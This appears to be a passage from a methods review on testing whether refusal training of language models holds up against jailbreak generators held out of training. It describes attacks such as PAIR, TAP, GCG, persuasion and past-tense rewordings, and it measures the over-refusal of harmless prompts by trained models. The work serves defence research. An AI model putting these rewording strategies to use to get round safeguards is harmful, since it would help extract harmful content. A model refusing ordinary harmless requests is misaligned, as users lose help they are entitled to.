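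cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Let s_AA be the average similarity between two prompts from generator A, s_BB the same for generator B, and s_AB the average between a prompt from A and a prompt from B. A useful measure of separation is

gap = (s_AA + s_BB)/2 − s_AB

The similarities within each generator are needed because s_AB can be low either because the generators differ or because the prompts from each are varied. Hu and colleagues report an average similarity of only 0.178 between prompts from their diffusion generator, lower than for GCG and another automated attack. Suppose s_BB and s_AB are both 0.18. If s_AA is 0.50, the gap is 0.16 and the generators differ clearly. If s_AA is 0.20, the gap is 0.01, and prompts from different generators are about as similar as prompts from the same one.

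With embeddings scaled to length 1, the gap has a simple meaning. If μ_A and μ_B are the average embeddings of the two generators, then

gap = ½ ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

This holds exactly if the averages include each prompt paired with itself, and very nearly in large samples if they don't. The gap therefore depends only on the centres of the two collections. Two generators with the same centre but very different ranges of prompts would have a gap of zero, which is a reason to report s_AA and s_BB as well.

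Similarity to the seed request is a separate measurement. *MIXAT* compares prompts in embedding space and finds that PAP's rewordings, combined with small numerical changes to their embeddings, are the least similar to the original request and closer overall to GCG's prompts. The paper takes this as a sign that training on the combination should help against attacks outside the training set. That hypothesis is reasonable, but distance from the seed is not always an advantage in a test, because a rewording can be far away either because its style is new or because it no longer makes the same request. A good held-out generator differs from the training generator in style while preserving the seed's meaning.

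### Why distance in style is not enough

Suppose two generators use the same five persuasion strategies but different rewriting models. A classifier might separate their outputs with 97% accuracy, but a refusal-trained model that had learned to refuse any request with a claim of professional expertise would perform equally well on both. The classifier would be detecting real differences in phrasing that this model does not use to decide whether to refuse.

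The developer should therefore compare strategies directly. People or a language model can label the strategies in a sample from each generator, as *WildTeaming at Scale* did when it counted wording tricks. The important figure is the share of held-out prompts that contain at least one strategy from the training data. If it is 80%, a model could achieve an ASR of 20% by refusing every prompt that contains a familiar strategy, without recognising harm. Reporting ASR separately for the other 20% gives a better test, if that group is large enough.

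A list of strategies can also look more varied than it is. It might count claiming to be a doctor and claiming to be a security researcher as two strategies, but both give a profession as the reason for the request. One check is to have another model summarise each prompt's framing in a fixed format, without the original wording, and train a classifier to identify the generator from the summary. If it can, the generators probably differ in more than phrasing. Maiorano acknowledges a related limit, that all 300 paraphrases came from one model and one prompting method, and suggests adding other paraphrasers and search-based attacks. Adding paraphrasers alone would mostly vary the phrasing.

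### When the seed requests overlap

A held-out generator doesn't help much if the test rewords requests that were used in training. The model may refuse because it was trained on the same underlying requests, and its low ASR will look like robustness to a new style. This seed-request leakage can occur however different the generators are.

Overlap between training and test data can raise refusal rates even when no request appears in both. In *TAP*, a paper unrelated to the attack of that name, Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models to label each request as one to answer, wait on, clarify or refuse. They first included 256 of HarmBench's 400 requests in the training data, and a version of the system refused at least 99.3% of the other 144. They then replaced all the HarmBench requests in training with about 500 from AdvBench, another public set. The same design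 now refused none of HarmBench's 400 requests, and a related design refused 3.1%. These were plain requests, so no generator's style was involved. The earlier success had depended on training with other requests from the same benchmark.

Removing a benchmark does not always have this effect. Preeti and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a broader set of 2,851 harmful prompts from several sources and in several styles. When they left out the HarmBench material, the model still refused all 144 held-back requests. The collapse therefore seems to come from the narrowness of the substitute data, not from a general inability to refuse requests from an unseen benchmark. It also shows that, in a held-out generator test, new seed requests from a familiar benchmark can be much easier for a model to refuse than new requests from elsewhere.

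Using two benchmarks with different names doesn't fully prevent overlap, because public collections borrow requests from each other. About 45% of JailbreakBench's 100 requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. Hu and colleagues train on requests from HarmBench and test on JailbreakBench, so their test set is worth checking for overlap. The base model may also have seen the requests. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that several recent models were trained on JailbreakBench's requests, because those models refused nearly all of the requests in plain form.

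To check their broader training set for overlap, Preeti and colleagues first excluded test requests whose opening 60 characters matched a training prompt, then computed the highest cosine similarity between each of the 144 test requests and any training prompt. This similarity was above 0.90 for two requests, between 0.80 and 0.90 for two more, and below 0.65 for 113. The two closest matches were requests for passages from different books in the same series. Using a check based on shared words, they also found that all 100 JailbreakBench requests were in the training set, so they did not treat that benchmark as held out.

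Such a check finds near-copies but not shared subject matter. All seven of HarmBench's categories of harm appeared in both parts of the 256/144 split. Developers who want to rule out help from shared subject matter can hold out whole categories or take the test requests from an independent source.

The opposite problem is a test set with too few distinct requests. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published prompts for one suffix attack all shared the same request and differed mainly in the suffix. They built a replacement with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffix, which shows whether the model recognises a request before any generator has changed it.

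### Naming the level reached

Someone could object that "different" has no natural boundary. All the generators here reword similar requests in the same language, and most use language models that learned from much of the same text. Any two generators share some features and differ in others, so a developer can always argue that they are different and a critic can always dispute it.

The objection is correct, but the test can work without a boundary if the claim is no broader than the comparison behind it. "Robust to rephrasing" doesn't specify the level at which the generators differ. "Robust to new requests that a different model rewords with the same strategies" does, and it makes clear that new strategies remain untested. The claim should also specify which training it concerns, since a developer who starts from someone else's model rarely knows which generators contributed to that model's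 earlier refusal training.

With a graded scale, a developer could still try several held-out generators and publish only the most flattering result. Choosing the generators and describing their parts before running the test makes this harder.

Testing at several levels can also help show what kind of variety the training data lacks. Suppose a model's ASR is 5% on new seed requests, 7% with a new rewriting model and 40% with new strategies, and that all three sets worked equally well on the model before the refusal training. The jump to 40% suggests that the model's refusals depend on familiar strategies and hardly at all on the original rewriting model's phrasing.

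## Running the comparison with one generator held out

An attack success rate (ASR) of 40% on a held-out generator is a good result if the model would have scored 90% without the refusal training, and a poor one if it would have scored 45%. Even a large drop may not be due to the rewordings in the training data, because training on plain harmful requests can also make a model refuse reworded ones more often. To measure the rewordings' effect, the developer has to train several models that differ only in their data.

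### Training and testing the models

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the base model, the seed requests, the number of training examples and the training recipe. Divide the seed requests into training, validation and test sets before rewording any of them.
2. Reword the training requests with each generator.
3. Train one model on each generator's output, one on plain harmful requests only, and, for each generator, one on the output of all the others.
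4. Choose checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and settings without using the generators held out from that model.
5. Reword the test requests with every generator, and test every model on all of them, including the base model with no added training.

With three generators, the comparison requires training seven models. Every model should get the same harmless examples. The models trained on all but one generator should get the same total number of reworded requests as the others, so each generator contributes fewer.

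The number of training examples needs to be the same for each generator because it can have a very large effect on refusals. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on randomly chosen jailbreak prompts. After training on 50 prompts, the model refused 125 of about 2,000 test jailbreaks, and after training on 100, it refused 461. On a second test set of the same size, refusals rose from 169 to 905. If one generator supplied 50 examples and another 100, the second might look better for that reason alone.

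Generators often yield different amounts of usable data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a reworded request only if the model refuses the plain version and answers the reworded one. The filter left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused. A weak generator would lose more of its output to this filter than a strong one. The simplest way to equalize the training sets is to cut each to the size of the smallest, with the same number of distinct seed requests in each.

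The all-but-one model's training data should also leave out close relatives of the held-out generator. Training on TAP would spoil a test on PAIR, for example. Relatives aren't always obvious from their names. Kang and colleagues plotted a model's internal states for 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and found that prompts from different methods often lay close together. This is a reason to check for relatives, but it doesn't prove that the methods are the same, because groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may separate in more dimensions.

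Choosing a checkpoint can easily fit a model to the held-out generator, even when none of that generator's output is in the training data. This happens if a developer saves ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on that generator. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem in evaluating a detector for prompts that try to make a chat system reveal its hidden instructions. It holds out each of four attack families in turn, excluding that family from both training and validation. The detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

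Adaptive generators such as PAIR need to be run again against each trained model. PAIR prompts written against the base model are easier for a trained model to refuse, because PAIR has not revised them in response to that model's refusals.

### Reading the results

The results form a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test generator. The figures here are invented.

| Training data | ASR on A | ASR on B | ASR on C |
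|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Plain requests only | 45% | 42% | 38% |
| A's rewordings | **5%** | 35% | 36% |
| B's rewordings | 39% | **6%** | 20% |
| C's rewordings | 41% | 18% | **4%** |
| All generators except the one tested | 36% | 17% | 19% |

The bold figures on the diagonal are from tests that used the same generator as training. All three are excellent, and a developer who had only one of them might claim that the model was robust to rephrasing. The other figures measure how far the training carries over to a different generator.

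Comparisons should run down a column, because some generators are stronger than others. In B's column, training on plain requests lowered ASR from 55% to 42%. Training on A's rewordings lowered it to 35%, so only 7 points of that 20-point drop came from using A's rewordings instead of plain requests. Training on C's rewordings lowered it to 18%. Since training on B also helps a lot against C, B and C probably share features that A lacks.

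If every figure in a column is about as low as the one on the diagonal, it hardly matters which generator the developer trained on. If the off-diagonal figures are close to those in the plain-only row, the models learned little that carries over to other generators. If a figure on the diagonal is high, the training did not work even on its own generator, so a high figure elsewhere in that row is not evidence about generalisation.

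The bottom row combines three models, each tested on the generator held out of its training. This row comes closest to a developer's real situation of training on every available generator and then encountering a new one. In this example, a developer who had only B and C would see single-digit rates on the diagonal and then a rate of 36% on A.

### Harmless requests in the same wording

Low ASR across the whole table would still not prove that a model recognises harm, since it might refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. To check, the developer rewords harmless requests with the training generator and compares the model's refusal rates on the reworded and plain versions. If the model refuses 3% of the plain requests and 50% of the reworded ones, the wording is causing refusals.

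Harmless rewordings can also go into the training data, where they make the generator's style a less reliable sign that the model should refuse. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used them in both ways while trying to stop a model from helping with one kind of weapon. They generated attacks with HarmBench's black-box methods, which need no access to a model's internals, and paired each attack with a refusal. They then took ordinary requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset, reworded them with the 40 persuasion techniques that PAP uses on harmful requests, and trained the model to answer them.

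Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 edit each training attack until it was harmless, changing as few words as possible. This second method is useful for adaptive generators such as PAIR, which revise a prompt when the target refuses. A target will usually answer a harmless request at once, so the search stops at the first draft, and PAIR's harmless prompts would look less elaborate than its harmful ones. Editing a finished attack avoids this problem because it keeps the framing that the search produced.

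The researchers trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on different mixtures.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks paired with refusals | 2,200 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 10,000 | 13,300 | 16,200 |
| Harmless persuasive rewordings | 4,000 | 3,700 | 1,900 |
| Attacks edited to be harmless | 2,200 | 3,700 | 1,900 |
| ASR on HarmBench test attacks | 1.7% | 0.55% | 0.39% |
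| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.3% |

About two thirds of the harmless test prompts were persuasive rewordings, so the low refusal rates suggest that the models had not learned to refuse prompts just for being persuasive. Refusals were highest in the version with the fewest harmless rewordings, but the mixtures differ in too many other ways to say whether that was the cause.

All three models passed this control and also withstood PAIR. Wang and colleagues considered the PAIR result unsurprising because PAIR's prompts resemble the training attacks. But all three models failed against prompts that the researchers had written by hand. A model can thus answer harmless requests in a familiar style but fail to refuse harmful ones in an unfamiliar style, so the harmless control can supplement the held-out test but not replace it.

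*WildTeaming at Scale* has a larger collection of harmless rewordings, with 78,706 requests reworded using the same tool as its harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws on them to teach models the difference between looking like a jailbreak and asking for harm. It samples four of the model's own answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt for training if at least one is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the filter kept 91% of the prompts. If refusals were spread randomly across prompts, only about 0.1% of prompts (0.175⁴) would have drawn four refusals, not 9%. The mistaken refusals must therefore cluster on particular prompts, and the filter removes the prompts the model refuses most often. A developer could keep those prompts by having another model write the answers.

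### The CHASE experiment

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment to this design in *CHASE*. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the same pipeline but different generators. They trained one copy to refuse rewordings from their own attacker and the other to refuse rewordings collected from PAIR.

Their attacker is a 14-billion-parameter language model whose instructions contain no jailbreak templates or examples. They ask only for one rewording that preserves the intent of the seed request. The attacker then learns by reinforcement, with the reward

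R = S × I

where S measures how convincing and specific an answer the rewording obtains (0 for a refusal), and I measures how well that answer fulfils the original request. Both lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying them gives the attacker almost no reward for a rewording that gets an answer by dropping the harmful part.

The refusal training has two stages. The first uses reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewordings that the base model had answered. After this stage, the model refused 48% of these rewordings. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on refusals of both the rewordings and the plain requests, along with helpful answers to ordinary Alpaca requests.

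Markasserithodi and colleagues tested both models with five attacks on 100 requests from the public safety dataset BeaverTails and 100 from JailbreakBench. They report the mean StrongREJECT score, where lower is better.

| Test attack and dataset | Base model | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.080 | 0.451 |
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.195 | 0.565 |
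| TAP, BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.310 |
| TAP, JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.434 | 0.229 |
| AutoDAN, BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.539 | 0.304 |
| AutoDAN, JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.128 |
| PAP, BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.241 |
| PAP, JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.298 |
| Translation, BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Translation, JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.115 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

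The means correspond to reductions of 28.6% for the PAIR-trained model and 43.2% for the CHASE-trained model. But the 28.6% includes the tests on PAIR itself, which account for more than three quarters of that model's improvement. Without the two PAIR rows, the reductions are 8.9% and 50.6%, so comparing the means understates how badly the PAIR-trained model generalised.

The PAIR-trained model's scores fell by 87% and 72% on PAIR but by only 9% and 13% on TAP, a close relative of PAIR, so whatever it learned was very narrow.

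The model trained on PAIR rewordings may not have learned PAIR's style, though. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't say how many PAIR rewordings they used or which seed requests these came from. If the seed requests overlapped with the test requests, the model could have learned to refuse those particular requests in something close to PAIR's wording. It's similarly unclear which requests the CHASE attacker was trained on. One appendix lists BeaverTails, while another adds JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests in total. Without the number of PAIR rewordings, we also can't confirm that the two models trained on equal amounts of data.

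The CHASE-trained model did worst on PAIR. On JailbreakBench it refused 11% of PAIR's attempts, the same rate as the base model. Its score fell only because its answers became less convincing or specific, which could reflect a general loss of quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the model fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. In a separate evaluation it resisted every prompt in a stored PAIR set, so it seems vulnerable specifically to PAIR's live revisions.

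On JailbreakBench prompts translated into languages with little training data, the CHASE-trained model did worse than before. Its score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and its refusals fell from 92% to 77%. The PAIR-trained model got worse by about the same amount, so the shared pipeline is a more likely cause than either generator's rewordings.

### Whether CHASE taught a broader style

The CHASE-trained model complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *AttentionSwitch* that the same base model, without added training, refused just 7.6% of them. The two groups used different judges, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. Markasserithodi and colleagues also report no refusals on 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, but the harmless half of the training comparison also came from Alpaca, so this is the equivalent of a same-generator test for harmless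 requests.

The refusals were far from even across XSTest's types of prompt.

| Type of safe prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Discrimination against a nonsense group | 40% |
| Alarming verbs with harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
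| Safe contexts such as games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret this as a learned response to fictional and role-play framings, which their attacker had come to use often. They regard the refusals as a worthwhile tradeoff because many real jailbreaks use such framings. But they also list it as a limitation that the model responds to features of the framing rather than the user's intent.

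By that description, CHASE taught the model a style, though a much broader one than PAIR did. The attacker started without templates but arrived at fiction, personas and hypothetical scenarios, which AutoDAN, PAP and TAP often use too. The test therefore used new search methods and rewriting models but probably few new strategies. A model that had only learned to refuse prompts that involve fiction would do well on all three attacks, but it would also refuse harmless questions about games and stories.

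However, fiction can't be the whole explanation, because the model also refused most prompts that used figurative language or alarming verbs with harmless targets, and these need no fictional setting. Some of the training seems to have made it more sensitive to particular words. The high refusal rate on fictional privacy prompts is also partly due to the prompts themselves, since GPT-4 refused 52% of those prompts in the original XSTest study.

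Two further tests would help to show whether the model relies on style when it refuses. One would run harmless requests through the CHASE attacker, and the other would use harmful requests from a generator that avoids fiction and role-play. If the model refused the first group and answered the second, it would be relying on style. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the contest between attacker and defender for two more rounds, which lowered the mean score to 0.115, a reduction of 76.0%. They give no XSTest results for those rounds, so the lower score may have come with still more refusals of harmless requests.

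### Fine-tuning on the past tense

Most experiments of this kind have no held-out generator. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn harmful requests into questions about how people did those things in the past. With up to 20 attempts per request, this raised the attack success rate from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 23% to 98% on R2D2.

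They then tried to remove this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 JailbreakBench requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 requests, reworded in the same way. They kept these 394 rewordings fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data from about 19,300 down to about 900.

| Refusals as a share of training data | ASR on past-tense rewordings | Over-refusal |
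|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The experiment supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's conclusion that developers can defend against past-tense rewordings by including examples of them in the training data. The refusals carried over to 50 new requests, so the model had not just memorised the training requests. But at the 30% setting, the model also refused most of the 100 harmless requests on similar topics used to measure over-refusal. Part of the drop in ASR at that setting must therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general.

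The experiment lacks a second generator, although the researchers already had one that reworded requests in the future tense. Its rewordings succeeded on 25% of requests with the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testing the fine-tuned models on them would have shown whether the training helped with a closely related change of wording. A set of harmless history questions would have been equally useful, because a model that had learned to refuse any question about how people once did things would score perfectly on the attack success rate test. The over-refusal set covers the same topics as the harmful requests but doesn't match their tense.

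*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) still uses the same generator for training and testing. It trains on PAIR rewordings of 100 HarmBench requests and tests on PAIR rewordings of 100 others, which properly separates the requests.

### Training on plain requests alone

Obidov and colleagues found that a defence trained only on plain harmful requests worked almost as well as one trained on a mix of plain requests and jailbreaks. They trained the defence, AttentionSwitch, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and tested it on 2,115 harmful prompts, divided equally among plain requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The defended models rejected 96.44% of the test prompts when the 15 harmful training prompts were all plain requests, and 96.58% when those 15 came equally from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG. Three repeat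 runs of the mixed training averaged 96.74%, so the gap between the two kinds of training is no larger than the variation between runs.

They also trained on human-written jailbreaks alone and on GCG alone, which gives a small version of the full table. The figures are rejection rates averaged over five models, so higher is better.

| Training data | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine test sets |
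|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Plain requests | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| GCG | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |

Models trained on a given type of request refused that type only slightly more often than models trained on other types. Models trained on plain requests rejected 94.4% of the human-written jailbreaks, compared with 98.9% for models trained on those jailbreaks. The relative difference is larger for failure rates, 5.6% against 1.1%, but both are far below the undefended models' 42.8%. Training on plain requests also increased over-refusal only slightly, from 8.6% of XSTest's safe prompts for the undefended models to 10.3%.

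These results are limited evidence about ordinary refusal fine-tuning, because AttentionSwitch works differently. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, selects 20% of the attention heads (the components that pass information between different parts of a text), and learns to strengthen or weaken their output. It learns only tens of thousands of parameters, in models with billions, and its training targets are refusals the model already produces. It may therefore have too little capacity to learn a generator's style in any detail, and may mostly strengthen the model's existing tendency to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 15 harmful prompts reached a similar rejection rate, 96.14%, but the models then gave helpful answers to only 24.64% of ordinary harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues did not try ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests alone.

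Two details of the experiment make the plain-only result look better than a strict test would. The researchers tuned their settings on a validation set that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, so neither was fully held out from the plain-only models. PAIR was held out, but the 93.8% comes from a fixed set of prompts. When Obidov and colleagues ran PAIR from scratch against models trained on 15 plain requests, the average rejection rate was 81.5%, still well above the 48.9% without a defence.

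The result still shows why the comparison needs a plain-only model. If Obidov and colleagues had trained only on GCG, they could have credited the 92.3% on PAIR to adversarial training, although training on plain requests did slightly better. CHASE has no plain-only model, so some of its 43.2% could in principle come from the 800 plain requests in its training data. The PAIR-trained model is a partial substitute, because it went through the same pipeline with the same plain requests. Its scores on the other four attacks fell by only 8.9%, so most of the CHASE-trained model's larger improvement on them probably comes from the rewordings.

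## Scoring the results and judging how sure they are

Suppose training on one generator's rewordings cuts ASR from 45% to 5% on that generator, but only from 42% to 35% on a held-out one. Most of the benefit clearly did not carry over. We also need to measure how much did, and estimate how far chance or the test's settings could have changed that figure.

### The transfer ratio

For any generator g, the relative reduction is

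R(g) = 1 − (trained model's ASR on g) / (baseline model's ASR on g)

and the transfer ratio compares two such reductions:

transfer ratio = R(held-out generator) / R(training generator)

A transfer ratio of 1 means ASR fell by the same proportion on both generators. A ratio of 0 means it did not fall on the held-out generator, and a negative ratio means it rose there. In the example, ASR fell by 17% on the held-out generator and 89% on the other, so the transfer ratio is 0.19.

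The example uses generators A and B from the invented table in the previous section, with the model trained only on plain requests as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the model with no added training, which scored 60% and 55%, the ratio rises to 0.40, but this includes the effect of training on plain requests. Even with this more generous baseline, the only one available from CHASE's results, its PAIR-trained model has transfer ratios to TAP of only 0.11 and 0.18 on the two datasets.

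Low baselines make the ratio unreliable. If a held-out generator succeeds on 4 of 100 requests before training and 2 afterwards, the relative reduction is 50%, but one more success after training would make it 25%. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum baseline, say 20%, before running the test. The ratio is also unreliable when the reduction on the training generator is small, because dividing by it can give a result near 1 even if the training barely worked on either generator.

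There is no natural cut-off for a good ratio. For a model trained on PAIR, a ratio of 0.9 on TAP may be weaker evidence than a ratio of 0.6 on a generator with new strategies and a new search method.

### The number of attempts

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewordings succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o with one attempt per request, and on 88% with twenty. If a held-out generator gets more attempts than the others, its higher success rate can therefore look like a failure of refusal training to generalise.

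Suppose training cuts the success rate of each attempt from 30% to 3% on both generators. With one attempt per request, ASR falls by 90%. With twenty independent attempts, it falls from 99.9% to 45.6%, a relative reduction of 54%. A developer who allowed one attempt for the training generator and twenty for the held-out one would get a transfer ratio of 0.60, even though the training worked equally well on both.

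Published comparisons do mix budgets in this way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The paper's method had 392 responses per request to find a success, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2, repeating each one 50 times without rewording it, at a setting that makes responses highly varied. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. They thought many of these supposedly harmful requests were acceptable, which inflates the figure, but repetition alone clearly accounts for a lot of it.

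Giving every generator the same number of attempts helps, but one generator may gain more from extra attempts than another. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse with one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. They assume that each request has its own success probability, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. For a large number of attempts N,

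ASR at N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A small α means that many requests have a success probability near zero, so ASR rises slowly with more attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. It could put tests with different budgets on a common scale, but it assumes independent attempts. It therefore suits repeated runs of PAIR better than the successive revisions within one run.

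How the attempts are arranged can matter too. Nguyen and colleagues found that an iterative rewriting attack beat a science-fiction template by 32 points on one model. When they allowed each attack up to five responses and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

### The judge

The 88% for GPT-4o came from a GPT-4 judge. On the same runs, a Llama-3 70B judge gave 65% and a rule-based judge gave 73%. The relative reduction from training also depends on the judge, even when the same judge is used before and after, as with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's mildest fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

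| Judge | ASR before training | ASR after training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 24% | 68% |
| Llama-3 70B | 47% | 10% | 79% |
| Rule-based | 73% | 38% | 48% |

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the expected result is

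measured ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

Suppose that the true rate falls from 50% to 5% on both generators and that TPR is always 90%. FPR is 2% on responses to the training generator but 15% on responses to the held-out one, perhaps because its prompts draw long, rambling answers. Measured ASR then falls from 46% to 6.4% on the training generator and from 52.5% to 18.75% on the held-out one. The transfer ratio is 0.75, but its true value is 1. If the developer knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

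a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Recent studies suggest that error rates vary between attacks and models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels, using 6,642 responses from four models. On a balanced sample, many judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's. These figures understate how well judges do overall, because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

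Judge errors can also change how attacks rank. In one of the audit's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured ASR had the lowest once ASR was corrected for the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. The audit did not cover adversarially trained models, which matter most here, so the size of these errors on them is still unknown.

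A judge can have high overall accuracy even if it never detects a success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing judging methods on 330 human-labelled responses that contained no stock refusal phrases. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. One method detected no successes but was still 77.9% accurate, because most of the responses were failures. Developers should therefore report TPR and FPR separately.

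Punctuation can cause a judge to mistake refusals for successful attacks. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first used a judge that looked for refusal phrases, and measured attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A language-model judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The first judge's phrase list used only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 Llama-3.1-8B refusals with curly apostrophes as successes. The apostrophe error is certain, although Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated the second judge against human labels.

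Some judges also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict, but the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The stricter rule isn't necessarily more accurate, since a response that the judge flags 90% of the time would pass all ten checks only 35% of the time. The test set had only ten prompts, but setting the temperature to zero is still an easy way to remove this noise.

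### Response length

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model may generate can change ASR by up to 30 points when the judge looks for refusal phrases. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens. A short limit could also affect generators unequally. If one generator asks for a story, the model may use its first hundred tokens to set the scene, and a judge that sees only those tokens will miss any harmful content that follows.

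### Rewordings that lose the harmful request

Some rewordings make a harmful request harmless. When Huang and colleagues checked whether responses fulfilled the original request, ASR fell sharply for some attacks that restate, break up or repeatedly revise a request. The model had complied with a request that the rewording had changed.

The effect of harmless rewordings on a held-out test depends on how the judge scores answers to them. Suppose that 20% of the held-out rewordings have become harmless, and the trained model answers all of them but only 5% of the rest. A judge that counts any willing answer as a success gives an ASR of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%, which looks like a failure to generalise. A judge that checks answers against the seed request gives 4%. With the second judge, the harmless rewordings count as failures both before and after training, so they don't change the relative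 reduction, but they still lower the baseline and waste part of the sample.

Before testing any model, developers should have people or a language model check that each rewording keeps the intent of its seed request. These judges should not know which generator wrote the rewording or how any model responded to it. Developers should use the same rule for discarding rewordings from every generator. The share discarded is worth publishing, because a high share may mean that the remaining sample is unusual.

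### Adaptive and static rewordings

Adaptive rewordings test a model harder than static ones, so pairing a static training generator with an adaptive held-out one can create a gap between their results, and the reverse pairing can hide one.

If the developer kept only the stored prompts that worked on the baseline model, the baseline ASR can be too high. Suppose each prompt succeeds half the time. The developer tries them all once, keeps the successes and records a baseline ASR of 100%. A second run of those prompts on the same model would give about 50%, so a trained model could appear to halve ASR without having improved. The developer should run the selected prompts on the baseline model again and use the second result as the baseline.

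### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every prompt has a transfer ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio is only meaningful alongside refusal rates for harmless requests from the same generators. One way to combine them is the difference

D(g) = (share of harmful rewordings refused) − (share of harmless rewordings refused)

A model that refuses everything has D = 0. In the earlier invented example, the style learner also has D = 0 on both generators, while the harm learner has D = 87%. A high transfer ratio together with a high D on the held-out generator is much better evidence that the model recognises harm than a high ratio alone.

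### Uncertainty from the requests

With a limited number of requests, some of the difference between two rates may be due to chance. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a true rate when the developer observes a share p of n requests:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

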